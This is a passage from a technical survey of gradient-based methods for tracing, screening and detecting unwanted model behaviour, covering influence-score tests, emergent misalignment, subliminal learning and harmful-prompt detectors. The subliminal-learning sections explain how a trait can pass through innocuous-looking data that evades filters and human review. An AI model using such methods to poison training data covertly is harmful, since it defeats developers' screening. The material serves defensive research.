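Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern and every initialisation. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another pattern's. Removing the sentences ranked highest by BM25 had less effect, so shared words don't explain the result.

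For the five patterns with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of those examples also did less damage than removing the influential sentences that lacked the pattern. Sentences that look irrelevant can therefore be real causes, and a reviewer who dismisses them as mistakes may miss much of what the model learned the behaviour from.

The largest drops were generally for patterns the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues also caution that the scores may not predict the size of the drop and may miss redundant groups. The study took 270 training runs and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even with such small models.

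Results for fine-tuning are less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, mainly looking at whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted a group, doubled its weight, or rewrote its replies while keeping its instructions.

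Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't help. Rewriting the replies had much larger effects in the intended direction, and rewriting influential examples generally worked better than rewriting random ones.

They found a similar pattern for refusing harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model's scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher is better. With unchanged data, the model scored 0.841.

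| Change to the data | Examples predicted to strengthen refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of either influential group moved the score in the opposite direction from the prediction, and deleting random examples lowered it more than deleting those predicted to support refusal. These differences of a few hundredths may be noise, in which case the predicted effects were too small to detect. Rewriting replies to comply had a large effect even for random examples, and on one other benchmark, rewriting random examples did more damage than rewriting either influential group. When the examples predicted to strengthen refusal were rewritten to refuse, the score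 on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, also worsened, from 0.516 to 0.252.

Rewriting an example changes its gradient, so Luo and colleagues don't treat the success of rewriting as confirmation of the influence prediction. That success shows that the scores can find places in the data where new replies have a strong effect, but not that the original replies caused the behaviour.

Both studies changed about 2.5% of the training data, but deletion worked only in the grammar study. One likely reason is that the models in that study learned everything from the corpus being tested. A pretrained model may already be able to refuse, and the remaining fine-tuning examples may also train it to refuse. Deleting the highest-ranked examples from fine-tuning data therefore may not remove a behaviour.

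### A procedure for testing influence scores

The following test suits a fine-tuning set or a small pretraining corpus, where dozens of runs are affordable.

1. **Choose the behaviour and the test questions.** Use one set of questions to calculate influence and another to measure the result. Decide in advance how large a change would matter.

2. **Choose the groups to remove.** Take the highest-ranked examples, the lowest-ranked examples, BM25's top choices and a random group matched for length and word frequency. All four should be the same size. Also prepare a version of the data without any example that plainly shows the behaviour, to check whether removing data can change it at all.

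3. **Start by removing 2.5% of the data, then repeat with about 1%.** The larger removal is easier to distinguish from noise, while the smaller one puts less strain on the straight-line approximation. If the top examples are near-duplicates, remove the whole cluster and match its size in the other groups.

4. **Use at least five seeds.** Keep the initial weights and data order the same across groups for each seed, apart from the missing examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses five matched seeds for GPT-2 and draws a new random group for each. If a method is no better than random removal, it has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five comparisons, but a 1 in 8 chance of winning three out of three. With the unchanged data and the version without plain examples, the first removal size takes 30 runs and the second adds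 20.

5. **Compare the highest-ranked group with the random group.** The scores fail if removing the highest-ranked examples doesn't change the behaviour more than random removal, in the predicted direction, for all five seeds. They also fail if the average extra change is smaller than the amount chosen in advance. If removing every plain example has no effect either, the test can't distinguish bad scores from a behaviour that the model learned elsewhere.

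6. **Compare the highest-ranked group with BM25's choices.** If BM25 does as well, the gradients have added nothing useful for this purpose, and keyword search is much cheaper.

7. **Check the lowest-ranked group.** Removing it should move the behaviour in the opposite direction, relative to random removal. If it doesn't, the sign of the scores is unreliable, and they can at most suggest which examples to inspect.

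8. **Run an LDS test if the size of the predicted effect matters.** Train on at least 32 random halves with two seeds each and apply the corrections from Vary and colleagues, which takes 64 more runs. A correlation that can't be distinguished from zero is a failure. A value near the 0.46 that EK-FAC reached on GPT-2 would support a rough ranking of datasets, but not a precise forecast of what removing one of them would do.

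## Screening fine-tuning data before training on it

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer wants to know which examples would teach it something unwanted. Reading the examples or running a content classifier over them will catch many, but what a model learns from a text also depends on how that model generalises. Gradients are one way to account for this.

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data leads to broadly bad behaviour, shows why screening matters. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to coding. According to *人工知能*, Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set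 of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some of its answers contained violent advice.

Someone reading that dataset would find the security flaws but would have no obvious reason to expect violent advice from a model trained on it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the requests in the training data presented the insecure code as educational. A tool that scans code for flaws would flag both versions of the data.

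### Data that carry a trait without showing it

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training text contains nothing objectionable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student then often names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues had language models inspect the data and put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait.

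A short gradient argument explains how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then shift by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, for whatever input the student trains on. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

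η × JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this change with Δ is η times the squared length of JΔ, which is never negative. So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if their outputs don't differ. If the teacher's shift came from one gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, to a first approximation, even though the student isn't trained on the data used to compute it.

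The two-weight model from the first section illustrates this. The student has weights (0.5, −0.25). The teacher has taken one step on the input (2, 4) with label 1, which gave it weights (0.6, −0.05). The student now trains only on the input (1, −1), for which the teacher's logit is 0.65 and its own is 0.75. A step of size 0.5 towards the teacher's logit changes the student's weights by 0.5 × (−0.1) × (1, −1) = (−0.05, 0.05). Its logit for (2, 4) rises from 0 to 0.1, so it has learned part of what the teacher learned from (2, 4) by training on a different input. Training on (2, −1) would teach the student nothing, because both models have a logit of 1.25 for it.

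The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. If they don't, the student has a different matrix of derivatives, K, and its step is proportional to KᵀJΔ, which can point away from Δ. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the result for a network whose task outputs are separate from the outputs the student copies. That derivation also requires both models to have the same derivatives to rule out a negative effect, and the paper describes the single-step case as an idealisation.

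The teacher's shift must also be small, and it must affect the outputs that the student copies. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small image classifiers on digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's answers about digits. Convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected network passed on about 41% of it. In a separate experiment, students learned more as the teacher's shift grew, then less once it passed a certain size.

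The argument does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether they do, using a network with ten outputs for digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student averaged 55% accuracy on digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for copying and for recognising digits had a positive dot product on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of the gradient at each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

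That tiny cosine is a problem for screening because it is smaller than the typical error from compressing gradients to 8,192 numbers. Comparing compressed gradients for a single batch could easily miss an alignment that has a large effect over a whole training run.

### The training recipe matters as much as the data

In language models, subliminal learning also depends on how the student trains. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The student learns to add a similar vector itself. Even before training, the average gradient on the teacher's numbers had a small, consistent component along this direction.

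With Adam, training amplified that component and the student acquired the preference. The student did not acquire it with plain gradient descent, because a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Blank and colleagues mention other work in which plain gradient descent succeeded after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result. Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference in any of the three models they tried.

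Nief and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and both weakened at higher and lower ranks. The prompt also made a large difference. At rank 32, a Qwen student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A dataset can therefore pass a screen run under one recipe and still affect a model trained under another.

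Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tried to detect a teacher model's trait in its data before any training on that data. They made each teacher favour an animal by adding a steering vector, collected number lists from it, and ran the original model on the lists. In Gemma 2B, the average gradient with respect to the activations correlated with the steering vector for the teacher's animal, but the average activations did not.

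The result is also narrow. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and for teachers biased by a system prompt, neither gradients nor activations gave any useful sign of the animal. The researchers also had the correct vectors to compare against, and they say they would probably not have identified the signals without them. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for wouldn't have those vectors. The signal may also have little to do with meaning. Adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student share made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, which suggests that accidental connections in the network carry the signal.

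When the teacher had a system prompt, searching for that prompt may work better. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered readable prompts that named the teacher's trait, sometimes from datasets that did not pass the trait on to a student.

### Which bad advice does the most damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) gave influence scores a harder test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using openly bad data. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They then asked the model 44 general questions, ten times each, and had another language model score the replies from 0 to 9. Replies scoring below 3 counted as misaligned.

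For the behaviour's gradient, they used the score-weighted method from the Bergson library. They ranked the training examples by EK-FAC influence or by plain cosine similarity with this gradient. For each filter, they removed some of the data and retrained 12 times, with four initialisations and three data orders. These are the results for career advice:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned replies |
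|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Hardly changed |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful prompts and replies. It labels all of this advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence.

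The repeated runs were necessary because a rate of 45% measured on 440 replies has a sampling error of up to 2.4 percentage points, about half the drop from 45% to 40%. Differences between seeds add to that error.

The bad examples clearly differ in their effects, but filtering out the most influential ones is a weak remedy. A model trained without 1,180 of the most influential examples still gave misaligned replies 40% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, and the choice of which 5% to use moved the rate between about 20% and 60%. A developer who finds that a whole dataset consists of bad advice should reject it, because filtering by any ranking will not make it safe.

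The middle of the ranking is informative too. When Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data, the rate generally rose with influence, though not at every step. It was about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points higher for the most influential.

They could not determine what makes an example influential. One of the replies ranked most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. A low-ranked reply recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. Influential advice tended to be more plainly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by a language model's ratings of these qualities had less effect than selecting by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it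 were poor predictors of influence.

### Why the better classifier was not the better filter

Paulo and colleagues repeated the test with half good and half bad advice, because WildGuard might seem to be at a disadvantage when every example is bad. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores left slightly less misalignment than removing the fifth with the highest WildGuard scores.

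These results are compatible because AUROC gives every example of bad advice the same weight. Suppose four bad examples contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 units of misalignment and four good ones contribute nothing. A classifier that ranks all the bad examples first, in no particular order, has an AUROC of 1. Removing its top two eliminates 5 of the 10 units on average. An influence score might rank the examples worth 5 and 3 first, then a good one, then the other two bad ones. Its AUROC is only 0.875, but removing its top two eliminates 8 units.

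How much data a filter removes also matters. When half the data is bad, a filter that removes only a fifth of it doesn't need to find every bad example, and 96% of the examples that EK-FAC placed at either end of its ranking belonged there. A developer who wanted to remove all the bad advice would do better with WildGuard. If the EK-FAC scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.917 implies that removing the worst-scoring half of the data would miss about 16% of the bad examples.

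*Concept Influence* (2026) also tests its rankings by retraining on mixtures of half good and half bad examples. Real datasets usually contain a much smaller share of bad examples, so if even a small fraction of the good examples score high, they could outnumber the bad ones at the top of the ranking.

### Scores from another model or from after training

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same datasets, and all ten became misaligned. The examples that mattered most varied more from model to model. For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two datasets it was sometimes negative. Scores from different seeds of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

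Filtering OLMo's data with another model's rankings still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own. Rankings from a model in the same family were not reliably better than rankings from a model in a different family. For example, when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's data was filtered with scores from the 14-billion-parameter model, the effect was only half as large as with its own scores.

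A more basic obstacle to using these scores in advance is that Paulo and colleagues computed them with the misaligned model that a screen is supposed to prevent. They computed the gradients at the last checkpoint, after training on the bad advice, and used the misaligned model's replies for the behaviour's gradient. Their results show that influence scores can trace misalignment after it appears, but not whether scores from the original model would rank the examples equally well.

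The method would get a much weaker signal from the original model. More than 95% of OLMo's replies were aligned before fine-tuning, so 440 replies would contain at most about 22 misaligned ones. For many questions, all ten replies would get similar scores, and the score-weighted gradient would be close to zero. One possible solution is to misalign a disposable copy of the model by training it on a small part of the data, then use that copy to score the rest. This is plausible for uniformly bad datasets, because 5% of the data was enough to misalign the model, but Paulo and colleagues did not test it.

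### Forecasts from activations

A screen could also try to predict the result of training without computing parameter gradients. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this task Data2Behavior. Their method runs the model on the candidate examples before fine-tuning and averages the last-token activations at each layer. It then adds these averages, scaled by a constant, to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. Any shift in the answers serves as the prediction of how training would change the model's behavior.

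They tested the method on datasets that favour a particular target (an animal, place or politician) but had passed keyword and semantic filters. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
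| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The one for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. These figures are also optimistic, because Wang and colleagues reported the best result over a range of constants, and someone who hasn't trained the model can't know which constant is best. They also treated small shifts on ordinary data as no change, which makes it hard to judge how often the method would raise false alarms.

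The forecast for the panda dataset took 449 seconds on one A100 processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. For a dataset of this size, forecasting saves about 35 minutes but gives a rough guess instead of a measurement. The saving would matter more for larger datasets. The forecast also covers only the dataset as a whole, so it can't show which examples to remove.

### Forecasts from reading the data

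*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can predict the outcome of fine-tuning by reading the dataset. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. For each question, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. Multiple-choice tests before and after fine-tuning determine the correct answer. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final evaluation.

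When they simply prompted leading language models for a forecast, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. A system that breaks the task into parts reached 0.80. In this system, one language model samples and searches the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. Another reads the report and rates how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

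- the rating for the failure mode in question
- the highest rating for any failure mode
- how often this failure has followed fine-tuning in other cases
- how often the untrained model already shows it.

Of the two ratings, the regression relies almost entirely on the highest one, so the system mostly assesses how corrupting the dataset is overall. Its probabilities are useful but far from decisive. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases had a positive outcome, so always forecasting 22% would have scored 0.17. A leading language model given the same four numbers ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant forecast.

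Chen and colleagues also asked each target model to forecast how training would change it. The AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, so these forecasts can't replace computing the update. They point out that the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

The system can also guide a filter for individual examples. When applied to 1,000 ordinary chat examples from the UltraChat dataset, this filter led to the least misalignment on multiple-choice tests for three of four models and tied for the least on the fourth. Results were mixed when compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, a difference within the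 margin of error.

None of the benchmark's datasets consists of neutral text from a biased teacher, such as lists of numbers. A forecaster that works by reading the data would probably find nothing wrong with such lists.

### A screening procedure and its costs

It makes sense to run the fastest checks first and compute gradients only if a trial run goes wrong. The times below are for 6,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model and one A100 processor, assuming that a LoRA gradient takes 0.16 seconds per example, as in the work by Xia and colleagues, and that a training step takes about as long.

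1. Find out which model wrote the data. If it shares its starting weights with the model you plan to train, reading the text can't rule out subliminal learning. Regenerating the data with an unrelated model removes most of that risk.

2. Run a content classifier on every example, which takes a few minutes, and have a language model look for patterns in a sample of 100 to 200. Remove the bad examples, or reject the dataset if they make up most of it.

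3. Fine-tune a copy of the model that nobody will deploy, with the planned LoRA rank, optimiser and system prompt. Fine-tune another copy on trusted data for comparison. Each takes about 16 minutes, plus the time to generate and grade replies to a broad set of questions. Use the whole dataset if possible. If 1% of the examples are bad, a 5% sample will contain only about three of the 60.

4. If the first copy misbehaves, use its final checkpoint to compute a gradient for each example and for a few hundred graded replies. This takes less than 20 minutes. Cosine similarity is a reasonable choice of score, since it filtered almost as well as EK-FAC for Paulo and colleagues and needs no curvature estimate. Read the highest-ranked examples before deleting them.

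5. Retrain from the original weights without the highest-ranked fifth. For comparison, also train on the full data, without a random fifth and without the classifier's top fifth. With 12 runs each, this makes 48 runs, or about 11 hours of training, and about 21,000 replies to grade. If the misbehaviour is still above a limit you set in advance, discard the dataset.

The trial run protects the model that people will use, but it still creates a misaligned copy, which needs secure storage and should have no access to outside tools. A full trial on a much larger model may take too much compute. Influence rankings transfer poorly between models, so a short trial on the large model is probably more informative than a full one on a smaller related model.

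## Flagging prompts and answers by comparison with labelled gradients

Several detectors compute each prompt's gradient with a fixed reply, such as "Sure", as the target. They measure the cosine similarity between this gradient and a reference gradient averaged over labelled examples of one kind, such as harmful prompts. They flag any prompt whose similarity exceeds a threshold, or pass similarities from different parts of the network to a small classifier. A handful of labelled prompts can be enough.

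### GradSafe and its four reference prompts

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to detect harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, which are written to get help that a model would normally refuse. It used the chat version of Llama-2 7B and only four reference prompts. One harmful prompt asks for fake news about China, and the other combines a jailbreak template with a request for pornography. The two harmless prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

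Much of a gradient has little to do with harm, so Xie and colleagues looked for the parts that separate the two kinds of prompt. They cut the gradient of each weight matrix into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in total. For each slice, they averaged the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference and computed each prompt's cosine similarity with it. They kept the slice if the harmful prompts' average similarity exceeded the harmless prompts' average by more than 1. This left roughly 200,000 slices, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns. A new prompt's score is its average similarity with the reference over these slices, and GradSafe flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

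A cosine can't be larger than 1, so a gap above 1 means the harmless prompts have a negative average cosine. GradSafe therefore selects weights that would move in roughly opposite directions depending on whether the model learned to say "Sure" to the harmful prompts or to the harmless ones.

The two-factor form of the gradient shows what this selects. If one token dominates the gradient, row i is the error signal δᵢ times the activation a. For two prompts, the cosine between their versions of row i is

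cos(a, a′) if δᵢ and δ′ᵢ have the same sign, and −cos(a, a′) if they don't

All the rows of a matrix therefore have the same cosine apart from the sign, so choosing rows means choosing outputs whose error signal changes sign between harmful and harmless prompts. This relation is less exact when several tokens are important.

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, about 7% of them harmful, and on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, so random guessing scores about the same as the share of harmful prompts in the dataset, which is 0.07 for ToxicChat and 0.44 for XSTest.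 F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold.

| Detector | ToxicChat, area | XSTest, area | ToxicChat, F1 | XSTest, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 | 0.238 | 0.473 |
| Azure API | – | – | 0.594 | 0.686 |
| GPT-4, asked for a verdict | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2 7B, asked for a verdict | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |
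| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |

With only four labelled prompts, GradSafe did better than Llama Guard, a classifier of the same size made by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on about 10,000 labelled prompts and replies. It also did far better than asking the same Llama-2 model directly whether a prompt was safe. Most of the advantage over Llama Guard came from selecting slices of the gradient. With the cosine of the whole gradient, the area on ToxicChat was 0.633, about the same as Llama Guard's.

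The choice of harmful reference prompts matters too. The area on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042, when two prompts were drawn at random from a pool of ten, and it was 0.932 with all ten. Changing the harmless prompts made almost no difference.

None of the baselines was an activation probe, and trained classifiers have improved since then. The table compares GradSafe's F1 on ToxicChat with the scores reported in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026).

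| Detector | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.513 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, borderline prompts count as harmful | 0.689 |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 7B | 0.707 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.708 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.756 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, borderline prompts count as safe | 0.828 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | 0.835 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4B | 0.845 |

GradSafe is now well behind the best classifiers, one of which has under a billion parameters. The score also depends heavily on the definition of harm, since the same model gains 14 points between the two Qwen3Guard rows when borderline prompts count as safe. A developer can train a classifier on a written policy, whereas GradSafe mostly inherits the policy that its underlying model learned in safety training. Labelled data can adjust that policy. When Xie and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the slices' cosines, using ToxicChat's training set,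 the area rose from 0.755 to 0.816 and F1 from 0.707 to 0.725.

GradSafe's main remaining advantage is that it needs little data. Qwen3Guard's training set has 1.19 million samples, so a gradient detector may still be the quicker option for a new category of prompt with only a few known examples.

### Ignoring the sign, or adding a refusal

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, kept the reply "Sure" but discarded the signs of the gradient entries, so their detector, GradCoo, compares only which parameters have large gradients. For each part of the network, it divides the similarity to the harmful reference by the sum of the similarities to the harmful and harmless references, then averages these ratios. The area rose to 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest.

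Without the step that removes signs, the area on XSTest fell to 0.575. This doesn't prove that signs are uninformative, because a similarity divided by a sum of similarities makes sense as a proportion only if both are positive. If signs are kept, the sum can be close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, compute two gradients for each prompt, one with the reply "Sure" and one with "Sorry". They use ten harmful and ten harmless reference prompts and flag a new prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. They then make the model begin its reply to a flagged prompt with words such as "Sorry, I can't".

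The paper's headline claim of 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe at comparable recall applies only to XSTest. On ToxicChat, false positives increased. The published rates also divide false positives by all prompts, including harmful ones. Dividing by harmless prompts alone, which the underlying counts make possible, gives the rates users would experience.

| | ToxicChat, GradSafe | ToxicChat, two replies | XSTest, GradSafe | XSTest, two replies |
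|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 66.4% | 72.7% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Flagged prompts that were harmful | 75.5% | 67.3% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| False alarms, share of all prompts | 1.55% | 2.54% | 7.11% | 3.33% |
| False alarms, share of harmless prompts | 1.7% | 2.7% | 12.8% | 6.0% |

On XSTest, the two-reply detector raises 15 false alarms instead of 32 and misses 18 harmful prompts instead of 10. On ToxicChat, it catches more harmful prompts but also raises more false alarms. Requiring a second score can only remove flags, so the extra flags on ToxicChat must come from a looser threshold on the "Sure" score or from the different reference prompts. The results on these datasets don't show how much the refusing reply contributes. Comparing the two detectors at equal recall, with the same 20 reference prompts, would isolate its effect.

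Chiniya and colleagues also give two accounts of where the thresholds come from, either the 20 reference prompts or precision-recall curves on the two test sets. The second would make the results optimistic. The detector flagged 99.8% of AdvBench prompts, but AdvBench has no harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

The reported delay before the first token is only 13 to 18 milliseconds. This seems low for two backward passes, since one backward pass through a 3-billion-parameter model took 38 milliseconds on faster hardware in the hallucination work described next.

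### Predicting wrong answers

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use the same method to predict hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They tested 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets covering general knowledge, school science, obscure people and things, and common misconceptions. A language model labelled each response as correct, incorrect or not an answer.

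The fixed replies are "Sure" and "Unfortunately". For each label, reply and layer, Kamat and colleagues average the gradients of one matrix in the feed-forward block to get a reference. They then compute the cosine similarities between a new question's gradients and the references, which gives a short list for each layer. A small transformer makes a prediction from these lists.

Accuracy was 71% to 78% for separating correct answers from incorrect ones and 94% to 99% for separating answers from abstentions, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstention result is of limited use because the models always chose their most likely next token, so simply running them would show whether they declined to answer.

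The baseline comparison covers correctness on general-knowledge questions. Semantic entropy, in the table, samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

| Method | AUROC across the 11 models | Cost relative to one ordinary pass |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.73–0.79 | 1 |
| Activation probe, last layer | 0.69–0.77 | about 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74–0.81 | 10 |
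| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 | 1.5 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 | 2 |

Grad Detect scored 0.09 to 0.14 higher than the only activation probe it was compared with, but that probe was a weak baseline. The probe scored below plain confidence for every model, although the text of the paper says it outperformed all the output-based methods. It also read only the last layer, while Grad Detect used every layer, or five in one version. A fairer comparison would feed activations from the same layers to the same small transformer that Grad Detect uses. Without that comparison, the result doesn't support the paper's claim that gradients contain information about correctness that activations lack.

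Kamat and colleagues also claim that the last five layers concentrate over 97% of the useful signal. Their layer tests don't support this:

| Layers used | Average accuracy over 11 models | Share of full accuracy | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Last five | 74.9% | 99% | 96% |
| First five | 73.7% | 97% | 92% |
| None (guessing) | 50.0% | 66% | 0% |

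The first five layers alone do nearly as well as the last five, so the signal is spread through the network and is largely the same in each group of layers. This is partly because the error signal passes through all the later layers before it reaches an early one. Using the last five layers is still sensible because backpropagation can stop early, which cut the time per question from 92 to 68 milliseconds. An ordinary forward pass takes 45 milliseconds.

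Grad Detect also does not use the model's answer, so a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question get the same score. The method therefore predicts whether the model is likely to answer a question correctly, which may partly reflect how hard the question is. A classifier given only the question would show how much of the accuracy comes from question difficulty.

### What a fixed reply measures

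The gradient for "Sure" depends heavily on what the model would otherwise have output. Suppose a reply can begin with one of only three words, and a model gives them the probabilities below. The output error for each word is its probability, with 1 subtracted for "Sure" only.

| Prompt | "Sorry" | "Here" | "Sure" | Error at the output | Cosine with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model would refuse | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | (0.90, 0.05, −0.95) | 1.00 |
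| Harmful, model would refuse | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.80, 0.10, −0.90) | 1.00 |
| Cake recipe | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 | (0.01, 0.59, −0.60) | 0.55 |
| Harmful, jailbreak succeeds | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.05, 0.55, −0.60) | 0.60 |

The two prompts that the model would refuse have almost identical errors, because in both cases learning to say "Sure" would mean unlearning "Sorry". The successful jailbreak has an error closer to the cake recipe's, although it is the prompt that most needs flagging. Part of the score therefore measures how likely the model is to comply. A detector won't necessarily miss the jailbreak, though, because gradients inside the network also depend on activations, which may still reveal it.

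Xie and colleagues' tests fit this account. When they replaced the chat model with the original Llama-2, which has had no safety training, the area on XSTest dropped from 0.936 to 0.574. That model was presumably trained on plenty of text about bombs and fraud, but it hasn't learned to refuse requests about them. The choice of reply also mattered. "I'm sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure", with an area of 0.914, while the neutral reply "I" gave only 0.687.

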